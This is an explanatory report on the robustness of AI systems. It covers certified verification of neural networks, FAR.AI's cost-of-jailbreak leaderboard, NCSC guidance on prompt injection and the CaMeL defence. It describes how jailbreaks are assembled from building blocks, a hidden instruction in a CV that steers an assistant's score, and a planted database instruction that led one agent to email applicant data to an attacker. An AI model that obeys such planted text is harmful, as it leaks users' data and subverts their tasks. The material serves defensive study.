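| h₁ | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Margin | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The lower bound on the margin combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.1. Because the bound is negative, the method can't rule out an error and gives no certificate.

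The input is in fact safe. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ stay positive throughout the perturbation set, so the ReLUs change nothing and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.7. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x₂ = 0.4. The interval bound is too low because it combines h₁ = 1.3 with h₂ = 0.7, which cannot occur together. The first requires x₁ = 0.9 and the second requires x₁ = 1.1. *TorchLean* (2026), a paper on software for machine-checked proofs about neural networks, explains that intervals do not track how values depend on each other, so the bounds can become very loose as layer after layer mixes those values.

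For this input, the interval bound on the margin is 0.3 − 4ε and the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε. Intervals can therefore certify changes up to 0.075 per feature, half the true limit of 0.15.

In a full-size network, the same calculation handles a whole layer at once. If the layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds b, and the incoming intervals have centres μ and half-widths r, the new centres and half-widths are

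$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is the formula for the worst change to a linear classifier, applied to every value in the layer. Gowal and colleagues put the total cost at about two ordinary runs of the network.

Intervals are usually too loose to be useful on a network that wasn't trained for them. Gowal and colleagues found that training can fix much of this. For each training image, they compute the worst scores the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The training loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss on these worst scores, and ε starts at zero and grows slowly. The intervals become tight as the network adapts. Unlike the search in adversarial training, the interval calculation can never underestimate the worst loss, so a low value guarantees that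 the worst loss on those images is low.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this method raised the share of test images that a network labelled correctly and with a proof of robustness from about 22% to 32%. Researchers have since improved on this result using the same basic tool, interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds as central to all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training.

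### Sound and complete verifiers

A verification method is sound if every certificate it gives is true. It is complete if it also certifies every safe input. Interval bounds are sound but not complete, since they failed to certify a safe input in the worked example.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a complete verifier for networks with ReLUs. The verifier turns the network into a set of equations and inequalities, adds the condition that the network fails, and searches for a solution. Any solution is an actual input on which the network fails. If no solution exists, the verifier has proved the network safe for the perturbation set it checked.

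The ReLUs make this search hard. Each can be active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning zero. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of these states, so checking each one separately is possible only for very small networks. Reluplex instead allows a proposed solution to violate some of the ReLU equations temporarily, repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

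Katz and colleagues tested their verification method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which can be on or off in about 2 × 10^90 combinations. They proved several properties, including that the system will always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice.

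They also prove that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast in every case. Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true safe radius on every network, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified methods.

Many newer complete verifiers use branch and bound, which combines quick, loose bounds with splitting. In the same small network, with input (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the second ReLU is active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others. Interval bounds again give a lowest margin of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1.

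A tighter method replaces the ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. Over this range h₂ never exceeds 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this upper bound for h₂ shows that the margin is at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.8, which has a minimum of 0. This lower bound is better than −0.1 but still not positive.

So the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If the ReLU is inactive, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. If the ReLU is active, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.7, which is again at least 0.1. Both cases are safe, and together they cover every permitted input, which completes the proof. In a larger network, each case may contain other ReLUs that could be active or inactive, and the verifier keeps splitting until it has settled every case. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) speeds this up by including the splits in a bounding method that runs well on graphics processors.

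Defenders who can't run many splits can stop at the straight-line bounds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) compares three such methods. Intervals are the fastest and loosest. DeepPoly carries straight-line bounds through the network in one pass, and α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines, which takes longer but gives the tightest bounds of the three. Li and colleagues report that even the best method that treats each ReLU separately usually certifies a radius between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than the one a complete verifier finds.

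Li and colleagues, whose survey includes results up to August 2022, found that complete verifiers could handle networks with about 100,000 neurons if the networks were trained to be easy to verify, but only about 10,000 neurons and six layers otherwise. In practice a complete verifier also needs a time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per image, tried a looser method if the verifier ran out of time, and counted the image as unsafe if both failed, which can make the certified accuracy too low but never too high.

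Soundness is also harder to achieve on a real computer, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of additions. Li and colleagues cite two teams that used rounding errors to fool complete verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that interval bounds can allow for rounding if the defender knows the exact order of additions in the deployed system. There is no such guarantee if the order is unknown or varies from run to run.

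### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A developer can also build a network whose output changes only slowly as its input changes, instead of analysing a finished network. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. If the margin has constant L, an input change of size d can lower it by at most L × d, so the network is safe against every change smaller than the margin divided by L.

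For the worked network, such a constant is the product of the constants for its three steps. In the ℓ2 norm, the first step, from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), multiplies every distance by √2. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. The last step, which subtracts h₂ from h₁, multiplies distances by at most √2. The product is L = √2 × 1 × √2 = 2.

At the input (1, 0.5) the margin is 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15. Changing each feature by up to 0.1 moves the input by at most about 0.14 in this norm. The Lipschitz certificate therefore proves the input safe against the same changes for which interval bounds failed. The radius is also exact here, since lowering x₂ by 0.15 brings the margin to zero.

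For a network with a separate score for each class, Brau and colleagues give the ℓ2 version as

$$R=\frac{\text{top score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where L is the constant for all the scores together. The √2 is there because an attacker can lower one score while raising the other. Producing the scores takes one run of the network, and the developer can work out L in advance, so each label comes with a certificate almost for free. Mangal and colleagues therefore consider these networks ideal for certification in live use.

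On most networks the formula gives a radius close to zero. Multiplying the layers' constants assumes that each layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the next layer does. This rarely happens, and the overestimate compounds with every layer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a single constant for a whole network can still certify a useful radius if training includes the certificate, which some researchers had thought impossible. Such training makes the bound on the constant several orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary training does.

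Developers can keep the constant small by adding a penalty to the training loss, though this enforces the limit only approximately. They can also write each layer's weights as a formula that never yields a constant above 1, or use a training method that moves only between weights with that property. The network must still learn to produce large gaps between its scores because, as Brau and colleagues note, a network with a constant of 1 and tiny gaps gives certificates that are correct but useless.

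These networks used to be very hard to scale up. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports versions with one to two billion parameters that work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

These proofs do not yet extend to language models. Language models rely on attention, a layer that weights each part of the text according to its relation to the other parts. The layer computes these weights from its input and then multiplies that same input by them, so its sensitivity has no upper limit and it has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed modified attention layers that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no network built from them that has been certified at radii comparable to those of older image models.

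### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f without analysing the network. For an input x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, uses f to label each one, and returns the most common label. The noise added to each colour value is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), with standard deviation σ.

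Suppose f gives the label A to a share p of the noisy copies, and an attacker then moves x by δ. The noisy copies move with it, but if δ is small, the new cloud of copies overlaps heavily with the old one. f's labels in the overlap haven't changed, which limits how much the share of votes for A can fall.

The worst case for the defender is a base classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, and with everything beyond the boundary labelled as something other than A. In the direction of the attack, the noise is then a simple bell curve. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Moving x towards the boundary by a distance ‖δ‖ reduces the share of votes for A to

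$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true whenever ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. An attack of size 0.3 could reduce A's share to 75% at worst, and one of size 0.64 could reduce it to a tie. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these vote shares alone. Earlier proofs for the same technique gave smaller radii.

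Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample:

1. Label a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and pick the most common label as A.
2. Label a large number of fresh copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, put it into the formula and return A with its radius. Otherwise give no answer.

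If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the label A, the lower bound on p is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63. With 90 of 100 copies, the bound drops to 0.775 and the radius to 0.38. Even if all 100,000 copies get the label A, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, because no finite sample can prove that p is exactly 1.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so a company that certified g and then shipped f to save computing time would have no guarantee. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, certifying 1,000 inputs produces at most one false certificate on average. In live use, g also estimates its vote from a sample, and it gives no answer when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker inside the certified radius can't change the majority but may be able to make the vote close enough that g often gives no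 answer.

The formula makes no assumptions about f, but p is high only if f recognises noisy images. Ordinary networks do this badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. With σ = 0.25 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise typically has an ℓ2 size of about 97, while the certified radii are around 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise.

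In 2019, smoothing was the only certified method that anyone had shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The same classifier labelled 67% correctly when no certificate was required. At radius 1.0, their best classifier certified 37%. They used 500 test images, so each figure has a sampling error of about ±4 percentage points. Other researchers have since certified more.

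With a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one colour value by half its range, or 100 values by about 13 steps each on the usual 0-to-255 scale. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the whole photograph, each value moves by only a third of a step. Smoothing with Gaussian noise therefore gives weak guarantees against attackers who may change every value a little.

Cohen and colleagues also attacked a smoothed classifier with perturbations just outside its certificates. They found adversarial examples for 17% of the certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% within twice the radius, so the true limit for those 53% was at most twice the certified one.

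### What each method can certify

A low certified accuracy may mean that the network is fragile or that the tester chose a verifier that doesn't suit it. Li and colleagues found that networks trained for one kind of certificate often do badly with another. A network that stays accurate under noise may still be hard to verify with interval or branch-and-bound methods, because many of its ReLUs could be either active or inactive within the allowed perturbation. A network trained for interval bounds may perform badly on noisy copies of its inputs. A supplier should therefore name the verification method along with the radius and the norm. The table draws on the survey by Li and colleagues and the tutorial by Brau and colleagues.

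| Method | What a certificate proves | Suitable models | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval and straight-line bounds | No permitted change alters the label, usually with a limit of ε on each value | Networks of moderate size; intervals need special training | Certain, but safe inputs may get no certificate |
| Complete verifiers (constraint solving, branch and bound) | The same; if the input is unsafe, the verifier finds an example | ReLU networks, from small to moderate size | Certain, and settles every input given enough time |
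| Lipschitz bounds | No change smaller than a calculated radius alters the label, usually in ℓ2 | Networks designed or trained to have a small constant; not standard language models | Certain, but the radius may be too small |
| Randomized smoothing | No ℓ2 change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) alters the majority vote | Any classifier that copes with noisy inputs, at any size | Holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, for the smoothed classifier only |

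## Robustness as attacker cost and limited damage

Neither proofs nor attack tests can show that a chatbot will resist every prompt. Many security engineers therefore plan for failure and call a system robust if making it fail is expensive for the attacker and does little damage.

A rough estimate of a company's yearly loss from attacks is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the company $5,000. The expected loss is $50,000. The company could try to lower the success rate to 0.01%, which would be hard to achieve and harder to verify. It could also restrict what the model can do, so that a success costs only $50. Either change reduces the expected loss to $500. Making attacks more expensive reduces the number of attempts, because some attackers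 give up.

This calculation suits frequent, moderate harms such as fraud, but it is a poor guide to harms too severe to tolerate even once, such as help with a biological weapon.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and first author of the taxonomy of attacks, claims to have proved that every model will fail for someone. His paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails (the rules, filters and monitors that block forbidden prompts). In NIST's June 2026 announcement, Vassilev concludes that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

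The argument has three main premises. Prompts can be of any length, so there are infinitely many. There are also infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. Guardrails work like a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the proof is valid.

Vassilev then follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

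1. Pick a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
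4. This program has a fixed part plus the number n, which takes up very little space. If n is a million, writing it takes 20 bits. With a fixed part of 10,000 bits, the whole program is 10,020 bits long, far below a million.
5. If the program ever output an x, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement about x would be false. A checker that accepts only valid proofs therefore never accepts one, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

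As a result, some true statements about forbidden prompts have no proof that the checker will accept. This doesn't imply, as Vassilev infers, that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a guardrail can refuse the prompt without knowing that length. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the system stops the prompts in the proof.

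A simple counterexample is a system that refuses every prompt. It is useless, but nobody can jailbreak it, even though the theorem holds for its checker too. Nobody can jailbreak a bank's chatbot that accepts only 50 prewritten questions with staff-checked answers either, and the theorem holds for its checker as well. Another problem is that Step 3 needs a fixed-length program that can pick out the forbidden prompts. If "forbidden" means everything the policy ought to block, the proof assumes the existence of the perfect filter that Vassilev wants to rule out.

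Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a table could in principle list the right verdict for each one. The table would be far too large to build, but that obstacle has nothing to do with Gödel.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which also builds on Gödel, concludes that a system may be safe even when no proof of its safety exists in a given formal framework.

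Vassilev's remarks on language support the practical conclusion better than the theorem does. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A filter given only these words can't allow the historian's request and block the thief's. If it blocks both, blocking the historian is a false positive. A general-purpose chatbot meant to be useful will therefore sometimes refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. Experience so far also fits the claim that attackers get through. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attacks that unlock a whole range of harmful requests, Davies reports that testers broke every system they tried.

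### Testing, updating and recovery

In the NIST announcement, Vassilev recommends that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails against each one found, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. These measures, which don't depend on the proof, aim to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Vassilev compares this to ordinary software, where finding a previously unknown flaw has often taken the resources of a state.

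Some companies are making such testing routine. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, recommends automatically running a set of attacks after every model update, prompt change or reconfiguration.

Updating also depends on developers hearing about attacks that outsiders find, but outsiders have little incentive to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe inconsistent reporting channels and non-disclosure agreements that keep findings from the public. Looking for harmful outputs breaks the developers' terms of use, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to breaking them.

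Davies gives some evidence that sustained defensive work makes models harder to attack. Over six months, the time testers needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. A defender who measured only whether testers eventually succeeded would have seen no improvement.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, expressed the cost of an attack in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models for "universal" jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a given area. The five areas were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak, whereas one that works on a single request may have succeeded by luck.

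The testers started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The testers ran all 1,500 against each model.

Trying every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the testers screened the attacks in three rounds. In each area, an attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both rounds then had to work on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that area.

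| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 (estimated) |

The result surprised some people in the field. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently "fairly bearish" about defences against this kind of misuse, according to his interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

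The ranking differs by area. In biology, neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded a universal jailbreak, so the estimate of more than $14,200 also applies to them there. The previous version of Grok yielded ten in biology under expert guidance. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 yielded about as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor, or more.

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The dollar figures in the table are for random search. They leave out wages and the cost of building the tools, so they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues recommend reading them as a measure of relative difficulty, not as an absolute price.

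FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with the results. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of these building blocks can reliably get operational help with the five kinds of threat. The standard requires resistance only to attacks that defences already in use elsewhere can stop. Timm and colleagues recommend meeting it with several independent layers, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors of the model's reasoning and internal signals, because one layer may catch an attack that another misses. They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on such layers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

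Like AutoAttack for image models, the standard is much better at exposing weak defences than at confirming strong ones. It leaves out attacks that adjust to a model's replies. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that such attacks can change how models rank. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that governments require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would be reasonable for excluding the weakest products.

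Developers have released newer models since July. In December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that covers some of them, but it measures attackers' success rates, not their costs. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection: attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Prompt injection and jailbreaks are different attacks, so Argon's result doesn't show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

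### What $14,200 measures

The $14,200 floor comes from a search in which 1,000 random attacks all failed. If a share q of such attacks would work, the chance that 1,000 independent draws all fail is (1 − q)^1000, which falls below 5% once q is above about 0.3%. So with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks work. An attacker who draws at random would need at least 333 attempts on average, and Timm and colleagues convert this into dollars using the price of a query and the number of queries needed to test each attack.

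The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same building blocks, so it doesn't cover attacks based on a new idea or designed by an expert who knows where to look for weaknesses. The 500 expert-guided attacks on these models also failed, but one person designed them, so they are not a random sample of what experts might try.

The $14,200 is also an average, so some attackers would spend less. If q is exactly 0.3%, one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 35 attempts, at a cost of at most about $1,500.

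The floor depends on how long the testers searched. If they had tried 2,000 random attacks and all had failed, the floor would have doubled with no change to the models. The floor is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show which is harder to break.

The table's most striking comparison, between $58 and $14,200, uses two different methods. The $58 is the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $14,200 floor comes from a more elaborate estimate of what an attacker would spend to find and confirm one jailbreak, with an allowance for near-duplicates. By that method, a jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok in the four areas where the testers found any, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini. The floor is about 70 to 140 times Grok's figures and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The gap is still very large, and the models stayed in the same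 order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. But the absolute figures vary a lot with the method. For cyber threats alone, the announcement gives the cost of a jailbreak on Grok as $24, while the more elaborate estimate is $206.

The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the responses that people labeled as successful jailbreaks. If they missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a recorded rate of 75%. The human-labeled sample also included responses from older Claude and GPT models, but none of those were successful jailbreaks, so the judges' miss rate on those models is unknown. The zeros in the table therefore show only that no attack passed a very strict test, and they don't rule out attacks that work half the time.

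### Reuse and weaker models

The price of finding a jailbreak can be very different from the price of using it. If F is the cost of finding it, m the number of uses before it stops working and c the cost of each use, then

$$\text{cost per use}=\frac{F}{m}+c.$$

A jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find and works 1,000 times adds $14.20 to the cost of each use. If the developer blocks it after ten uses, it adds $1,420. Constant updating therefore raises the attacker's cost per use even if it doesn't make the next jailbreak harder to find. If the finder publishes the jailbreak, they pay the finding cost F once, and everyone who copies it pays only the per-use cost c. Defenders who want to quote a price for attacking their system should also say how quickly they notice and block an attack in use.

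Defenders also have to compare the price with what the attacker stands to gain. A cost of $14,200 would deter someone hoping to make $500 from a scam, but not a state or a group with some money that wants to kill many people.

An attacker can also try another model. If four models are all good enough for the job, the attacker only has to break the cheapest one. In the FAR.AI results, someone who wants help with a chemical weapon could turn to Grok, so the much higher cost of breaking Claude or GPT would make no difference. A developer's safeguards add more to public safety when its model can do things that weaker models cannot.

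The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses this comparison in a draft system for rating jailbreaks used for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if attackers could already do the same with other models or tools. The other scores cover how many kinds of attack the jailbreak unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Because other tools improve, the same jailbreak might get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026.

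Switching to an easier system matters less when the attacker is after a particular one. A thief who wants one company's invoices has to fool the assistant that has access to them. The company can make such a theft less likely and limit what the assistant can do if someone fools it.

### The NCSC on prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to plan for prompt injections that succeed. In a December 2025 NCSC post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns security staff against likening the two attacks. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a field on a website, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

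Language models do not separate instructions from data. A model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to ignore instructions in it, which makes the model less likely to follow them but does not rule it out. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix.

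A "confused deputy" is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into misusing the program's own privileges. Engineers can usually repair such a program. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce both the chance of an attack and its impact. Anyone who connects a model to a tool should consider the worst that an attacker with direct access to that tool could do. The most important safeguard is ordinary code that limits what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. Logs of failed attempts to use tools can also give early warning, because an attacker will probably need several tries. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong technology for the task.

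David C mentions a simple rule that reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading an email from a stranger would then have no more access than that stranger. The Record, a news site, reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows more than this rule. It lets an assistant read a stranger's text and still use powerful tools, but that text can't add steps to the assistant's plan. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain how CaMeL works and test how far its protection extends.

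CaMeL gives two language models different jobs. The privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program for the task. It never sees the contents of emails, web pages or files. The quarantined model reads those contents but has no tools. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check a security policy before every use of a tool.

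Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to score a folder of CVs from 1 to 10 and email an invitation to everyone who gets at least 8. The privileged model writes a program with these steps:

1. Open each CV.
2. Ask the quarantined model for a score and the applicant's email address.
3. If the score is 8 or more, send the standard invitation to that address.

One applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to give a score of 10 and forward the other CVs. The quarantined model reads the instruction and may try to follow it. It can't forward anything, because it has no tools, the program has no step for forwarding CVs, and the model can't add one.

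The guarantee is that the assistant's actions stay within a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, a term from software security. The guarantee holds whatever wording the attacker chooses, as long as the interpreter works correctly. In that respect it resembles a certificate, but it covers the set of possible actions, not the model's answers.

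The applicant can still get the interview. The quarantined model processes the hidden line and produces the score, and a score of 10 triggers the branch that sends an invitation. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because the branch was already in the plan. An attacker can also put false information into a summary or supply a misleading email address. Security policies can prevent some of this, for example by blocking the sending of private data to an address that came from an untrusted file. But someone has to write those policies, and the policies can't show whether a score is fair.

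The software that enforces the plan also has limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some features of the language make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows.

### CaMeL with several agents

Companies increasingly have one agent hand tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the details to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the database contents as untrusted, but it put the summary into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

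They fixed the fault by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. They tested five models on 949 tasks with planted instructions. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with the two channels.

Two of the older models account for most of that average. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% without CaMeL to 0.5% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 24.6% to 0.4%. GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only mean the attacks were too weak for it. The two-channel system's design is a better reason to trust it than its rate of zero, because the design also covers attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

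### Tasks that CaMeL fails to complete

An ordinary agent can read a file and then decide what to do next. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program in advance, including the code that handles each tool's output, without seeing that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before the system worked reasonably well.

The test used 112 professional tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among four specialised agents, with no attacks present. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the separate channels lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

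How much performance an assistant loses with CaMeL depends on its tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for a single agent, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and performance was comparable to that without it. A company considering CaMeL should measure the loss on its own tasks. If the loss is large, staff may be tempted to switch the protection off or give the assistant a way around it.

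### A weak model in a contained system

One objection to containment is that it protects the system without making the model any harder to fool. CaMeL doesn't alter the model, so if a developer later connects it to a new tool outside the interpreter, the old attacks will work again. A supplier who calls the model "robust" because it ran safely inside CaMeL would be misleading the buyer.

Security engineers can reply that users need a safe system, and that engineers have always had to build with imperfect components. A prompt injection usually does harm through an action, such as a payment or an email. If the system can't take that action on a stranger's instructions, it matters much less whether the stranger fooled the model. The results for GPT-4.1 support this, because attackers rarely beat a system that contained the same weak model. Containment also doesn't require anyone to predict how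 the model will respond to every possible text.

The reply works well for harmful actions but badly for harmful answers. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon, the text itself does the harm, so removing the chatbot's tools would not help. The developer has to rely on refusals and on filters, many of which are models that an attacker may also fool, so the attacker's cost remains the more useful measure. The recruiter has a similar problem, because the hidden line in the CV does its damage by influencing the score. CaMeL can protect the other applicants' data, but the recruiter still needs a model that resists the hidden line, or a person who reads the CVs.

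## Do test results hold against attackers who adapt?

Researchers have re-tested dozens of published defences, and most of the original robustness figures were too high. The error ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to the defence's entire benefit, and it depends largely on how the original testers attacked the defence.

### Image defences that failed on re-testing

By 2017, most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so several teams tried to detect and reject the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten of the detectors they attacked.

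Some of the original tests used weak attacks, such as the one-step fast gradient sign method. Against a stronger attack, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even though the attacker ignored the detector. Most of the original papers also included no test against an attacker who knew about the detector. Two of the detectors, neural networks trained to spot altered images of handwritten digits, caught about 98% of images from a strong attack that ignored them. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool the detectors too, it succeeded every time, and the average change to an image was only 10 to 13% larger.

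Testing only on handwritten digits was another mistake. One detector nearly doubled the size of the change an attacker had to make to images of digits, but it was useless on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

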